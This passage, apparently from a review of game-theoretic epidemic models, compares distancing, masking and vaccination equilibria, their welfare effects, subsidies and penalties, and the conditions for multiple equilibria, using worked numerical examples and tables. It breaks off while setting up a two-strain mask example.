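A stationary equilibrium requires the infection level to stay constant over the period people care about. During an outbreak the level rises, and people may expect the danger to end at a certain date, such as when a vaccine arrives. Olson and Reluga solve a game in which infected people never recover, susceptible people can distance themselves at a cost, and everyone learns at the start how long the epidemic will last.

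Costs here are fractions of the loss from one infection, and the unit of time is 1/β, the time in which one infected person would infect one other if everyone else were susceptible. Distancing at a cost of c per unit of time multiplies a person's risk of infection by 1 − mc, where m is the efficiency of distancing, so the risk is zero at a cost of 1/m per unit of time. Because cost is proportional to protection, partial distancing is never better than both doing nothing and distancing completely, and people at equilibrium do one or the other.

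They also do so in a fixed order. Everyone waits, and then everyone distances until the end. The length of this last phase, x, solves

eˣ = eᵀ × I₀/(1 − I₀) × (m − 1 − x),

where T is the length of the epidemic and I₀ the fraction infected at the start. With m = 6, T = 6 and 2% initially infected, x is about 2.87. People go about normally for 3.13 units of time, by which point 32% of the population is infected, and then stay apart until the end. Infection remains at 32%.

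A person with foresight starts distancing only once the infected fraction reaches 32%. A myopic person would start at 1/m, or 17%, when the risk of infection begins to exceed the cost of distancing. The thresholds differ because a person who stays susceptible will bear a distancing cost of 2.87/6, or 0.48, over the rest of the epidemic. Infection costs 1 but saves that 0.48, so its net loss is 0.52, which raises the threshold to 0.17/0.52, or 32%.

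The three outcomes return here as three ways of using time. In the same epidemic, with price now meaning the cost of complete distancing per unit of time:

- Above 0.89, nobody ever distances. That is the infected fraction at the end of an epidemic in which nobody distanced, so the price exceeds the risk even at its highest.
- Below 0.018, everyone distances from the first day to the last.
- In between, everyone distances for part of the time, and there is one equilibrium duration for each price.

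Olson and Reluga state the boundaries in terms of the initial infection instead. With m = 6 and an epidemic that lasts 3 units of time, everyone distances throughout if more than a third of people are infected at the start, and nobody does if fewer than about 1% are. In the mask game, partial protection means that some people protect and others don't, but here everyone behaves the same way and is indifferent only at the moment of switching.

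The paper gives an example in weeks and dollars for a community of 10,000 people. Health officials detect the epidemic when 20 people are infected, and cases double every week at first. An infection costs $1,000, and complete distancing costs $10 a week. The table gives solutions to the equilibrium condition for a vaccine that arrives after one year and after two.

| Vaccine arrives after | People start distancing after | Infected by then | Weeks of distancing | Cost of distancing per person |
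|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 278 | 48 | $482 |
| 104 weeks | 8.1 weeks | about 3,500 | 96 | $959 |

A myopic person would start distancing at 144 infections in either case. With a two-year wait for the vaccine, distancing for the whole period would cost more than the infection itself, so people don't start until more than a third of the community is infected. Olson and Reluga find that distancing reduces the total burden noticeably only if the vaccine arrives in under 100 weeks, which is how long it takes for distancing to cost as much as one infection.

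Vaccination has the opposite timing. *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) describes a game in which people in several groups choose how much to socialise and at what rate to seek vaccination over a fixed period. Infection and vaccination both give immunity for the rest of the period, and the cost of vaccination is proportional to the rate. At equilibrium, people either seek vaccination at the maximum rate until a certain moment and then stop, or never seek it.

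This follows from their cost function. Let u(t) be the loss that a susceptible person expects between time t and the end, κ the effectiveness of vaccination and c its cost per unit of rate. An immune person expects no further loss, so seeking vaccination is worthwhile while κu(t) is greater than c. Since u(t) falls to zero as the end approaches, vaccination at any positive cost is not worthwhile near the end. Vaccination is most valuable early because it protects from the injection onwards, whereas distancing protects only while it lasts, and in Olson and Reluga's model the risk it removes is highest late.

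Whether a given person ends up vaccinated is then partly luck. Everyone in a group seeks the vaccine at the same rate until the same moment, but only some get it in time. Identical people can therefore end up divided into vaccinated and unvaccinated, even if none of them was indifferent between seeking the vaccine and not for more than an instant.

Liu and Dayanıklı also model people who care how many others are infected, and prove that these people keep vaccinating for longer under the same epidemic conditions. In their 80-day simulations, which use parameters based on survey data, vaccination and reduced socialising partly replace each other.

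Olson and Reluga prove that their equilibrium is the only one, even when people can choose any schedule of distancing. The proof relies on infection never declining in the model, so the reason to distance only gets stronger and people switch at most once. It also relies on proportional costs, which keep behaviour constant before and after the switch, so they can calculate exactly how long the epidemic lasts for each starting point. They expect the result to extend to distancing that blocks only part of the risk, but have not proved it.

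Neither feature is guaranteed in other models. If protection gets steadily more costly as people do more of it, behaviour changes continuously and the exact calculation is no longer available. If infected people recover and become immune, as with measles, the risk rises and then falls, and people may start distancing and later stop. Earlier work on that case either lacked a complete proof or relied on assumptions about costs that Olson and Reluga find debatable. They call the general question of uniqueness in epidemic games "still unresolved". Numerical solutions exist for epidemics with recovery, but finding one equilibrium by computer does not rule out others.

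## What does indifference imply for infection and welfare?

Between the two threshold costs, people are indifferent, and this fixes both how common the infection is and how much each susceptible person loses. As before, the infected fraction is

I = C/[(1 − α)ρβ],

which does not contain the recovery rate γ. In the mask example it equals one third of the daily price of a mask, so half the population is infected at a price of 1.50. (Prices in this section are per day, twice the figures in ten-day units.)

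An unprotected susceptible person loses ρβI per day, which equals C/(1 − α) at this level of infection. A protected person loses the same total, C for protection plus a fraction α of the unprotected person's loss. For example, if a mask costs 1.50 a day and removes half the risk, people are indifferent only when the risk it removes is worth 1.50, so protected and unprotected people both lose 3.00 a day. This loss doesn't depend on how contagious, long or severe the disease is, as long as the protection cost stays between the thresholds.

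The model counts the whole loss from an infection on the day a person catches it, so people who are already ill add no further loss. The average loss over the whole population is therefore (1 − I)C/(1 − α), or 1.50 a day in the example.

### What happens when the price or the disease changes

Each row of the table changes one thing in the mask example, starting from a price of 1.50. In the fourth row, infections are shorter, so the loss from each one also falls, from 20 to 16.67.

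| Change | Share of population infected | Share of susceptible people in masks | Average loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 1.50 |
| Mask costs 1.20 | 40% | 89% | 1.44 |
| Recovery 20% faster, same loss per infection | 50% | 40% | 1.50 |
| Recovery 20% faster, smaller loss per infection | 60% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Transmission rate 0.32 instead of 0.30 | 47% | 82% | 1.59 |

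Faster recovery alone brings no benefit. Infected people get well sooner, so masks become less worthwhile, and enough people stop wearing them to bring infection back to half the population. Because each illness is shorter, people catch the infection more often, every 17 days on average instead of every 20. The extra infections cost 0.20 per person per day, exactly what people save on masks.

Satapathi and colleagues say that the infected fraction falls as the recovery rate rises. This contradicts their formula for the mixed equilibrium, which does not include the recovery rate. In their simulated example, one sixth of the population is infected at every recovery rate where only some people protect.

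If a treatment also makes each infection less costly, infection becomes more common. In the fourth row, the price of 1.50 equals the new upper threshold, so nobody wears a mask and 60% of the population is infected. People are still better off than before, because each infection costs less and they no longer pay for masks. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020) similarly finds that making a disease milder during an outbreak raises the infection rate in the short run if infection is costly enough and there are many susceptible and infected people.

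A more contagious disease has the opposite effect. At a transmission rate of 0.32, fewer people are infected, but only because more people pay for masks, and the average loss rises. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021), which follows an epidemic over time, also finds that the peak infected fraction does not always rise with the transmission rate. The infected fraction is therefore a poor measure of a disease's harm when people can protect themselves.

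With two strains, the cost of protection determines the combined risk but not the number of people infected. In the simulated example of Maitra and colleagues, suppose protection costs 12.6 and the weaker strain mutates into the stronger at a rate of 0.1. If the rate of mutation from the stronger strain to the weaker rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the infected fraction rises from 66% to 73% because more of the infections are mild. A susceptible person loses 36 per unit of time in both cases.

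### When people look ahead

The recovery rate does affect how many people are infected when people have foresight. Their average loss over all days, healthy or ill, is C/(1 − α). At a price of 0.60, they lose an average of 1.20 a day, and half the population is infected. If the recovery rate rises by 20% and the loss from an infection stays at 20, the infected share falls to 40%. If the loss instead shrinks with the duration of infection, the infected share rises to 60% and nobody wears a mask. The average loss stays at 1.20 a day in both cases.

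*Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2010) finds the same pattern when protection is perfect and illness has a cost for every day it lasts. In the long run, infection rises when people recover faster and falls when the disease is more contagious, the reverse of what happens if behaviour never changes. The severity of the disease has no effect on long-run welfare, because someone who always protects never falls ill and bears only the cost of protection, and at equilibrium nobody can do better than that.

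Comparing only long-run states makes some medical advances look worse than they are. Toxvaerd considers drugs that lower the chance of catching HIV from an infected partner. People respond by taking more risks, and long-run welfare ends up slightly lower than before. But while infection climbs to its new level, people enjoy more contact at less risk. Toxvaerd cannot say whether this earlier benefit outweighs the later loss when people decide individually.

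McAdams, Song and Zou (2023), in *Equilibrium social activity during an epidemic*, find a related result for people who choose how socially active to be. If the benefit of activity does not depend on how many others are active, a modest cut in transmission has no long-run effect on society's welfare. Like Toxvaerd's result, this one depends on people adjusting their activity until the last bit is just worth its risk.

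### The best share for everyone together

An equilibrium share need not be the share that makes the population's total loss smallest. In the long run, new infections equal recoveries, γI, so infections cost ργI per person per day. Each case also leads to exactly one new case, which means that the fraction of the whole population in masks is (1 − I − 1/R0)/(1 − α). The total loss per person is therefore

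ργI + C(1 − I − 1/R0)/(1 − α).

Lowering the infected fraction by one percentage point saves 0.01ργ in infections and costs 0.01C/(1 − α) in masks. Neither amount depends on how common infection already is. If the first reduction is worth its cost, so is every later one, and if it isn't, none is. The best policy is all or nothing:

- If C is below (1 − α)ργ, everyone should protect.
- If C is above (1 − α)ργ, no one should.

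This assumes that αR0 is above 1. If αR0 is 1 or less, the cut-off is the same, but below that cut-off the best share of people protecting is the smallest one that ends the infection.

In the mask example, universal masking is worth it only if masks cost less than 1.00 a day. If everyone wears a mask while susceptible, the infected fraction falls from two thirds to one third, which saves 0.67 per person per day. People are then susceptible, and wearing masks, two thirds of the time, so the saving covers a mask cost of up to 1.00 a day. The table compares a price on each side of this cut-off.

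| Price of a mask | Loss if nobody wears one | Loss if two thirds of susceptible people do | Loss if everyone does | Equilibrium, myopic people | Equilibrium, people with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.07 | Everyone | Two thirds |
| 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | Two thirds | Nobody |

At a mask price of 1.50, myopic people protect too much. They lose 1.50 a day on average and would lose only 1.33 if masks did not exist. The same is true at every price between 1.00 and 2.00. At a price of 0.60, people with foresight protect too little, losing 1.20 a day when they could lose 1.07.

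Comparing the cut-off with myopic people's threshold costs shows that they never overprotect if R0 is 2 or less, and never underprotect if R0 is at least 1 + 1/α, which is 3 for the ordinary mask. Between these values, whether they protect too much or too little depends on the price. With an R0 of 2.5, they protect too little at a price of 0.80 and too much at 1.25. People with foresight who weigh all days equally never overprotect, because their upper threshold is always below the cut-off.

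The all-or-nothing rule compares long-run states and ignores the cost of moving between them. It also assumes that every infection does the same harm. If hospitals fill up when many people are ill, or if some infections cause lasting damage that accumulates, reducing infection is worth more than the rule implies. The finding that myopic people are better off without masks depends on this assumption, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a deadly disease.

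### Why voluntary protection usually falls short

An externality is an effect on other people that a decision-maker does not take into account. Protection has a positive externality because a person who avoids infection cannot pass it on. The usual claim that people protect too little when protection is voluntary is based on this benefit to others.

The mask example shows how large the benefit to others can be. Suppose the price is 0.60, people have foresight, and one more person starts wearing a mask whenever susceptible. That person neither gains nor loses on average, but infection falls slightly and everyone else together saves about 0.27 a day. Nobody has a private reason to provide this benefit, so too few people wear masks.

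At a price of 1.50, an additional regular wearer still helps others by about 0.18 a day but personally loses 0.51 a day. Myopic people ignore the benefit to others, which leads to too little protection, and overrate the benefit to themselves, which leads to too much. The second mistake is larger here, so on balance they protect too much.

Toxvaerd proves that people with foresight underprotect whenever recovery is possible. A planner who cares equally about everyone would choose more protection and a lower long-run infection level. Rowthorn and Toxvaerd add treatment to the model and find that long-run infection under individual choice is at or above the socially optimal level.

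The difference disappears when nobody recovers. In Toxvaerd's model, identical people then all start protecting at the same moment, after which no unprotected person is left to benefit from others' protection. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* finds the same for distancing during an epidemic of known length without recovery. The schedule that is best for the individual is also best for the population, so there is no free-riding.

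For vaccines, Chen and Toxvaerd trace the matching result to Francis (1997), who showed that a market for vaccination can be efficient without government help. In that model, people are identical, the vaccine is perfect, nobody recovers, and people can vaccinate at any time over an unlimited future. Chen and Toxvaerd show that the market can be inefficient if any one of these conditions fails. For example, if people differ, those who find the vaccine cheapest take it first and protect others who are not yet vaccinated. If infected people can recover, each person's best choice depends on how common infection will be later, and therefore on what others will do.

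Whether people distance too little or too much can depend on whether infection gives temporary immunity. In *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination* (Avery, Chen and McAdams, 2022), people choose how much to reduce their contacts, and each further reduction costs more than the last. If recovered people are immediately susceptible again, slightly more distancing than people choose always raises long-run welfare. With temporary immunity, they may distance too much, because immunity comes only after infection and they discount future benefits.

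In this case people distance too little. Solving the model with Avery and colleagues' parameters shows that people reduce their contacts by 31%, when 59% would be best. Avery and colleagues report a reduction of 4.15%, when 2.41% would be best, with under 4% of the population infected. Those numbers are wrong, because new infections would outnumber recoveries four to one and infection could not stay at that level.

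The claim is correct for other parameters. If the transmission rate is 3 instead of 0.9 and immunity lasts ten units of time instead of one, people reduce their contacts by 21% when 18% would be best. The difference in total loss is well under 1%.

Impatience also works differently in these models than in the mask example. Avery et al. and Toxvaerd spread the cost of illness over the days it lasts, so an impatient person gives too little weight to the illness itself. Myopic people in the mask game count the whole loss at once and ignore only what comes after it. The finding that myopic people overprotect depends on counting the loss this way.

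### Subsidies and penalties

A subsidy can correct underprotection in the mask example. People with foresight all wear masks once the price falls below 0.50, so at a price of 0.60 a subsidy of slightly more than 0.10 a day is enough. It cuts the average loss from 1.20 to 1.07, not counting the subsidy, which moves money from taxpayers to mask wearers.

The subsidy has to reach everybody. If a city pays only 30% of susceptible people to wear masks, others stop wearing theirs until the total is back at two thirds, and infection does not change. Toxvaerd warns more generally that because protection decisions are substitutes in the long run, paying some people to protect discourages others.

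In *Simple economics of vaccination*, Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas (2024) compare payments to vaccinated people, penalties for unvaccinated people and information campaigns that make the vaccine seem less costly. They use the Bauch–Earn model of vaccination at birth and show that total cost is lowest when coverage is just enough to eliminate the disease.

The table shows an example with an R0 of 5 and a fully effective vaccine that costs half as much as the disease. Amounts are averages per person, in multiples of the loss from one infection.

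| Policy | Vaccinated | Cost of vaccination | Loss from infection | Burden of penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Payment of 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Penalties for not vaccinating reduce infection but leave the total cost unchanged, because at equilibrium everyone has the same expected cost as a vaccinated person, which is 0.5 whatever the penalty. Once the disease is gone, a fifth of the population is still unvaccinated and bears the penalty, though vaccinating them would prevent no infections. Paying people to vaccinate avoids this waste, but the payment must cover the whole cost of the vaccine, because at the elimination level unvaccinated people no longer risk infection.

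Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas conclude that the best mix is an information campaign alone if the campaign is effective enough, and a campaign plus payments otherwise. Neither option includes penalties.

This conclusion depends on how the money is counted. A payment costs the government what the recipient gains, so it cancels out, but a penalty counts as a pure loss. That is reasonable for a rule that keeps unvaccinated people out of restaurants, because nobody receives what they lose. But a fine raises revenue, and if the government returned it to the public, a fine of 0.5 would lower the total to 0.40, the same as the payment.

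Two other assumptions favour campaigns and may make elimination look easier than it is. The model treats any fall in the perceived cost of the vaccine as a real gain, even if the campaign only corrects a mistaken fear. It also lets vaccinated people catch the disease in calculating their payoffs, but treats them as fully immune in calculating how the disease spreads. If the vaccine sometimes fails, elimination would require higher coverage than the model's formula gives.

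Avery and colleagues judge policies by their effect on infection and vaccination, not by total cost, and view fines more favourably. In their model, fining unvaccinated people raises vaccination and lowers infection, as does subsidising vaccines. Banning unvaccinated people from some activities also lowers infection, but it may reduce vaccination, because people with fewer risky contacts need a vaccine less. A subsidy for distancing always reduces vaccination, and can raise infection if many people are nearly indifferent about the vaccine.

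Better vaccines can have a similar side effect. Sorensen (2023), in *The role of vaccine effectiveness on individual vaccination decisions and welfare*, studies a group whose members decide at the same time whether to vaccinate. A more effective vaccine can lead fewer of them to vaccinate, and total welfare can fall. If a planner chose who was vaccinated, welfare would always rise with effectiveness, so the loss comes entirely from individual choice.

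The right size for a subsidy depends on how contagious the disease is. Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues calculate in *Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease* how much one more protected person benefits others in the long run. The benefit is largest when the disease is only just contagious enough to persist, so this argument does not justify the largest subsidies for the most contagious diseases.

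## When can more than one share be an equilibrium?

In the mask game, only one share can be an equilibrium because a mask is worth less when more people wear one. If masks became worth more as more people wore them, even over part of the range, the gain from a mask could equal its cost at two or more shares. The share a population reached would then depend on the share it started with.

If nobody protects and the gain from protecting is below its cost, nobody has a reason to start, so this is an equilibrium. If the gain would rise above the cost once enough people protected, there is also a mixed equilibrium at the share where the two are equal and everyone is indifferent. This share is a tipping point, because if slightly more people protect, the gain exceeds the cost and others join them, while if slightly fewer do, the gain falls below the cost and the rest give up.

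Balabanova and Duong prove that their vaccination game has an odd number of equilibria, alternating between stable and unstable and starting with a stable one. The result excludes borderline cases, such as a gain that touches the cost without crossing it. They count only the stable equilibria as Nash equilibria. By the usual definition, the unstable equilibria, or tipping points, are also Nash equilibria, but a population would not stay at one for long.

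### When protected people catch the infection anyway

A mask that halves the risk is worth little if the infection is so common that its wearer will soon catch it anyway. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*, build this into the SIS game. Let x be the rate at which an unprotected person catches the infection. The chance of catching it at least once in a unit of time is 1 − e^(−x), or 1 − e^(−αx) with protection. The gain from protecting is the loss from infection times the difference between the two:

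gain = ρ(e^(−αx) − e^(−x)).

When x is small, the gain is close to (1 − α)ρx, as in the mask game. When x is large, both terms are close to zero, so the gain is too.

In Liu and colleagues' main example, an infection lasts one unit of time on average and costs 6, while protection halves the risk and costs 1 per unit of time. The gain from protection peaks at 1.5, when x is about 1.39, and exceeds the cost only when x is between 0.47 and 3.11. Once infection levels settle, x is R0 − 1 if nobody protects and R0 − 2 if everyone does, so the outcome depends on how contagious the disease is. The table leaves out a very small payoff for conformity that Liu and colleagues include.

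| R0 | Gain if nobody protects | Gain if everyone protects | Stable outcome at a cost of 1 | Share of population infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0 | No one protects | 17% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 69% of susceptible people protect | 24% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.43 | Everyone protects | 33% |
| 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.23 | Everyone or no one protects | 56% or 78% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.70 | No one protects | 83% |

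Protection starts at an R0 of about 1.47 and becomes universal at 2.47. Between 4.11 and 5.11, universal protection and no protection are both equilibria. Above 5.11, universal protection collapses, while a population in which nobody protects stays that way. Liu and colleagues simulated 2,000 people and found that the jumps occurred where their formulas predicted.

At an R0 of 4.5, the order of the two threshold costs is reversed. The gain from protecting is 1.23 when everyone protects and 0.86 when no one does. If protection costs less than 0.86, everyone protects, and if it costs more than 1.23, no one does. At any cost in between, both outcomes are stable, and a tipping point separates them. At a cost of 1, the tipping point is 56%. If 60% of susceptible people protect, the rest will join them, but if only 50% do, they will stop protecting.

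At an R0 of 3, the gain from protecting rises from 1.40 when nobody protects to 1.50 when about three quarters do, then falls to 1.43 when everyone does. At a cost of 1.45, there are therefore two stable equilibria, one where nobody protects and one where 97% do, with a tipping point at 35%.

Liu and colleagues show that protection that halves the risk collapses at high transmission if the loss from infection is more than four times the cost of protecting. If the loss is less, the gain from protecting never reaches the cost, and nobody protects at any R0. So in this model, whenever people adopt imperfect protection at some transmission rate, they abandon it at a higher one. Perfect protection never collapses, because a protected person's risk stays at zero. For a mask that lets through a tenth of the risk, the state in which nobody protects becomes stable only at an R0 of about 19.

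### How much the collapse depends on the time people consider

The gain falls at high infection because the formula counts only whether a person catches the infection at all during one unit of time, which here is as long as an average infection. A mask that only delays infection within that period therefore gives no gain. The foresighted people of the earlier calculation compare long-run averages, so they benefit from a delay because it means fewer infections over the years. Their gain levels off as infection becomes more common, but it doesn't fall.

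The result depends heavily on the length of the period. If people decided ten times as often, with each decision covering a tenth of the time at the same cost of 0.1, the state in which nobody protects would become stable at an R0 of about 82 instead of 4.11. An R0 of 82 is several times that of measles. If an infection lasts ten days, the collapse is plausible for people who commit to a mask for ten days at a time, but not for people who decide every morning. Liu and colleagues present no data on how people judge such risks.

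They also examine what happens when people misjudge the transmission rate. At an R0 of 2.3, if people judge the rate correctly, the share who protect settles at 90% and 21% of the population is infected. If people think the disease spreads 1.6 times as fast as it does, everyone protects and 13% are infected. If people overestimate the rate by a factor of more than about 2.4, and few protect at the start, everyone concludes that protection is futile and 57% end up infected.

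If people instead underestimate the transmission rate by 12% at an R0 of 4.5, universal protection becomes the only equilibrium. Liu and colleagues conclude that alarming public messages can backfire when a disease is very contagious. That follows from their formula only if people respond to a high risk by giving up on protection, which they would not do over a short enough period.

When people differ in their number of contacts, those with the most contacts no longer always protect first. If each contact adds 0.2 to x and the costs are the same as before, people with three to 15 contacts protect. Those with fewer face too little risk to make protection worthwhile, and those with more expect to be infected anyway. Liu and colleagues found that, as transmission rose, protection declined gradually on a simulated network with very uneven numbers of contacts but collapsed abruptly on a network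 where everyone had the same number.

### Vaccines that reduce the risk without removing it

The same rise and fall appears in vaccination games, where the period is a lifetime. In the 2022 mpox model of *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, the smallpox vaccine cuts the risk of mpox by 85%, and infection gives permanent immunity. Let x now be the rate at which an unvaccinated person catches the disease, multiplied by the average lifespan. The lifetime risk is x/(1 + x) without the vaccine and αx/(1 + αx) with it, where α is 0.15.

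- At x = 1, the risks are 50% and 13%, a difference of 37 percentage points.
- At x = 2.6, they are 72% and 28%, a difference of 44 points, which is the maximum.
- At x = 10, they are 91% and 60%, a difference of 31 points.

Vaccination is worthwhile if its cost, as a fraction of the loss from mpox, is below this difference. Because the difference rises and then falls as the vaccination rate increases, the paper's incentive function can be zero at two rates.

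Historical data put the R0 of mpox at about 2.1. At that value, infection is never common enough for the difference to pass its peak, so there is only one equilibrium. The paper also considers double that transmission rate, which gives an R0 of 4.23, and describes this as not unreasonable for the 2022 outbreak. If nobody vaccinates at this higher rate, the difference is 43.7 points, which is past the peak.

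Suppose that the vaccine costs 44% of the loss from mpox. Solving the model's equations then gives three equilibria:

- Nobody vaccinates, which is stable.
- People vaccinate at a rate that would reach about a third of them during their lives if they didn't catch mpox first. This is a tipping point.
- People vaccinate at a rate that would reach about two thirds of them on the same basis, which is stable.

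The paper concludes that public policy should mandate at least the middle rate, because voluntary vaccination would otherwise decline to zero.

At an R0 of 4.23, more than one share can be an equilibrium only if protection costs between 43.7% and 44.2% of the loss from mpox. This range widens as R0 rises. The model best reproduced the early growth in reported cases at an R0 of about 6.8, though the paper considers this too high for mpox. At that value, the range would run from 38.8% to 44.2%.

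Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023), in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, derive general conditions for multiple equilibria when a vaccine is given at birth. If R0 is 2 or less, there is only one equilibrium. Above 2, there can be several if the vaccine's effectiveness is below 1 − 1/(R0 − 1)² and its cost is within a certain range. If the vaccine could also eliminate the disease at full coverage, several equilibria are possible only when R0 exceeds about 2.62. They conclude that a model with a perfect vaccine is a good enough approximation for less contagious diseases.

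Measles easily meets these conditions. With an R0 of 15, there can be several equilibria at any vaccine effectiveness below about 99.5%, and the measles vaccine is 97% effective. But they arise only if the vaccine's cost is between 64% and 70% of the loss from measles. At 67%, nobody vaccinating is stable, 29% coverage is a tipping point, and 82% coverage is stable. A perfect vaccine at the same cost would give a single equilibrium at 80% coverage. For the cost to be that high, parents would have to believe that the vaccine is two thirds as bad as the disease, which could happen only in a severe scare.

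These results also depend on how the vaccine fails. Augsburger and colleagues assume a "leaky" vaccine, which reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine, which protects some people completely and others not at all, can't produce several equilibria in a model like theirs, although they expect that it would. If such a vaccine works in 97% of people, the gain from taking it is 97% of an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk. That risk falls steadily as coverage rises, and so does the gain.

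### Diseases that are worse for adults

Chickenpox is usually mild in children and more dangerous in adults. When more children are vaccinated, the virus circulates less and unvaccinated people catch it later in life. According to *Epidemiological game-theory dynamics of chickenpox vaccination in the USA and Israel*, one person's vaccination can therefore make unvaccinated people's infections more severe. It can also make people who are already vaccinated more likely to be infected despite the vaccine. The paper finds that the increase in severity with age can reverse the usual shortfall in voluntary vaccination in both countries.

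The later age of infection can also raise the gain from vaccinating. Chalub, Doutor and colleagues (2023), in *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination*, model a disease with an R0 of 8, where childhood lasts 15 years on average and adult life 70. In their examples, a case in childhood is 15% as harmful as a case in adulthood. For a vaccine that never fails, their equations imply that if nobody is vaccinated, 57% of people catch the disease as children and 37% as adults. If half of newborns are vaccinated, an unvaccinated person's risk of catching it falls to 37% in childhood but rises to 46% in adulthood.

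As a result, the expected loss of an unvaccinated person first rises with coverage, from 0.46 to 0.52 of the cost of an adult case, and then falls. At a vaccine cost of 0.48, zero and 69% coverage are both stable, and 18% is the tipping point between them. Even with a perfect vaccine, there can therefore be several equilibria if the disease gets worse with age.

Chalub and colleagues mainly study a vaccine that protects some people for life and the rest only through childhood. If it protects 70% of people for life, the gain from vaccinating is 0.20 when nobody else does and 0.29 when everyone else does. At a cost of 0.25, it is stable for everyone to vaccinate and also for nobody to, and the tipping point is at about 37% coverage. People are better off if everyone vaccinates, with an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.46 if nobody does.

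A temporary subsidy can then have a permanent effect. In another example, the vaccine protects 60% of people for life and costs 0.35, and coverage starts at 50%. Without a subsidy, coverage would fall to zero. If society pays about half the cost, vaccination becomes worthwhile and coverage rises. Once coverage is high, society can reduce its share to about 30% and coverage will stay high. Raising coverage from zero would take a larger subsidy, about 68% of the cost. In the mask game, by contrast, coverage returns to its old level once a subsidy ends.

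### Doing what others do

People may wear a mask because others do, whatever the risk of infection. Let m be how much better off a person is each day for doing what everyone else does instead of the opposite. If a share z protects, conformity adds m(2z − 1) to the advantage of protecting. This is negative when fewer than half protect and positive when more than half do. A person then does better to protect if

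G(z) + m(2z − 1) > C.

As the share grows, conformity favours protection more, but G(z) falls. In the mask example, with prices per day, G(z) falls at a rate of 0.5 when nobody wears a mask and 2 when everyone does. The conformity term rises at a rate of 2m. If m is at most 0.25 a day, the combined gain therefore falls as the share grows, and there is a single equilibrium at every price. If m is larger, the combined gain rises at first, and some prices have more than one equilibrium. In general, the limit on m is (1 − α)²ργ/2.

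Conformity also moves the thresholds. Everyone wearing a mask is an equilibrium up to a price of 1 + m, and nobody wearing one is an equilibrium from a price of 2 − m. The thresholds are equal when m is 0.50. When m is higher, both outcomes are equilibria at prices between 2 − m and 1 + m. For example, if m is 0.80 and the price is 1.50, both are stable and the tipping point is at 30%, so mask-wearing spreads to everyone if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below. Without conformity, two thirds would wear a mask at that price.

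If m is 0.40 and the price is 1.65, the population can be in equilibrium with nobody wearing a mask or with 61% wearing one, and the tipping point between them is 21%. Conformity can therefore keep a population unmasked even when many people would wear masks if others did.

### Waves that never settle

Conformity can also keep a population from settling even when there is only one equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show this for a disease with an R0 of 1.8 and a loss from infection of 7. Protection halves the risk and costs 1 as before, but people revise their choices five times as fast as in the first example.

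With almost no conformity, the protected share swings up and down and then settles. When following a unanimous crowd is worth 0.2, a fifth of the cost of protection, the protected share and infection rise and fall in regular waves indefinitely, whatever the starting point. The only equilibrium share is about 62%, but the population never reaches it.

The two effects work at different speeds. If the share of people protecting drifts upwards, conformity immediately makes protection more attractive, and more people join. Infection then falls, which makes protection less worthwhile, but this takes time. By the time it outweighs conformity, the share has overshot. The share also overshoots on the way down, for the same reason. The swings can die out if conformity is weak or behaviour changes slowly.

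Solving the equations for this example shows that the waves continue when following the crowd is worth between about 0.11 and 0.55. They become longer as conformity grows, because each cycle passes closer to the state in which nobody protects, where change is very slow. Each peak of infection therefore also lasts longer. Above 0.55, the waves stop and nobody protects. Protection would be worth 1.55 to each person if nobody else protected, well above its cost, but following the crowd is worth more than the difference. In the first example, people instead give up protection because they expect to catch the disease anyway.

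### When one infection makes the next more likely

Satapathi and colleagues study a model in which people who have recovered catch the disease at a different rate from people who have never had it. The same costs can lead to two stable outcomes if recovered people are more susceptible, for example because infection weakened their immunity, but never if they are less susceptible.

When infected people wear masks in the simulated example, the transmission rate is 0.12 for people who have never been infected and 0.25 for people who have, and the recovery rate is 0.14. A first case among people with no history of infection leads to less than one new case on average, so a small outbreak dies out. But if more than about 15% of the population has already been infected, the disease can spread again, and it then infects people repeatedly until everyone has had it.

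Suppose protection costs 2 and leaves 60% of the infection risk, and an infection costs 125. Two outcomes are then stable. In one, there is no infection and nobody protects. In the other, 16% of the population is infected, and 83% of the recovered people who are not currently infected protect. Which one occurs depends on the population's history.

The gain from protecting still rises in proportion to infection, and more protection still means less infection in the second state. The uniqueness argument fails at its first step, because the same protected share can lead to more than one level of infection. The tipping point therefore comes from the epidemic dynamics. If people respond instantly and nobody has been infected before, an outbreak that starts with less than about 1.3% of the population infected dies out, and a larger one becomes permanent.

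How fast people respond can decide the outcome near this boundary. When 1% of the population was infected at the start, infection died out if people changed their behaviour much faster than the disease spread, but settled at 16% if behaviour and infection changed at the same speed. This is probably because half of the infected people start without masks in these simulations. If they put masks on slowly, they pass the disease on for longer, and enough people become infected to keep it going. When 5% were infected at the start, infection settled at 16% at every speed.

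### Masks that stop one strain better than another

Maitra and colleagues prove that, with two strains, there is only one equilibrium if protection works equally well against both. They leave the case of unequal protection open, but a simple example shows that it can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose a mild strain has an R0 of 3 and a severe one has an R0 of 2.5. Infections with either strain last one unit of time, and neither strain mutates into the other. Each infection costs 8 with the severe strain and 1 with the mild one. Masks remove 70% of the risk from the mild strain but only 20% from the severe one. Each person can carry only one strain at a time, so in the long run the strain that spreads better under the current level of protection drives out the other.

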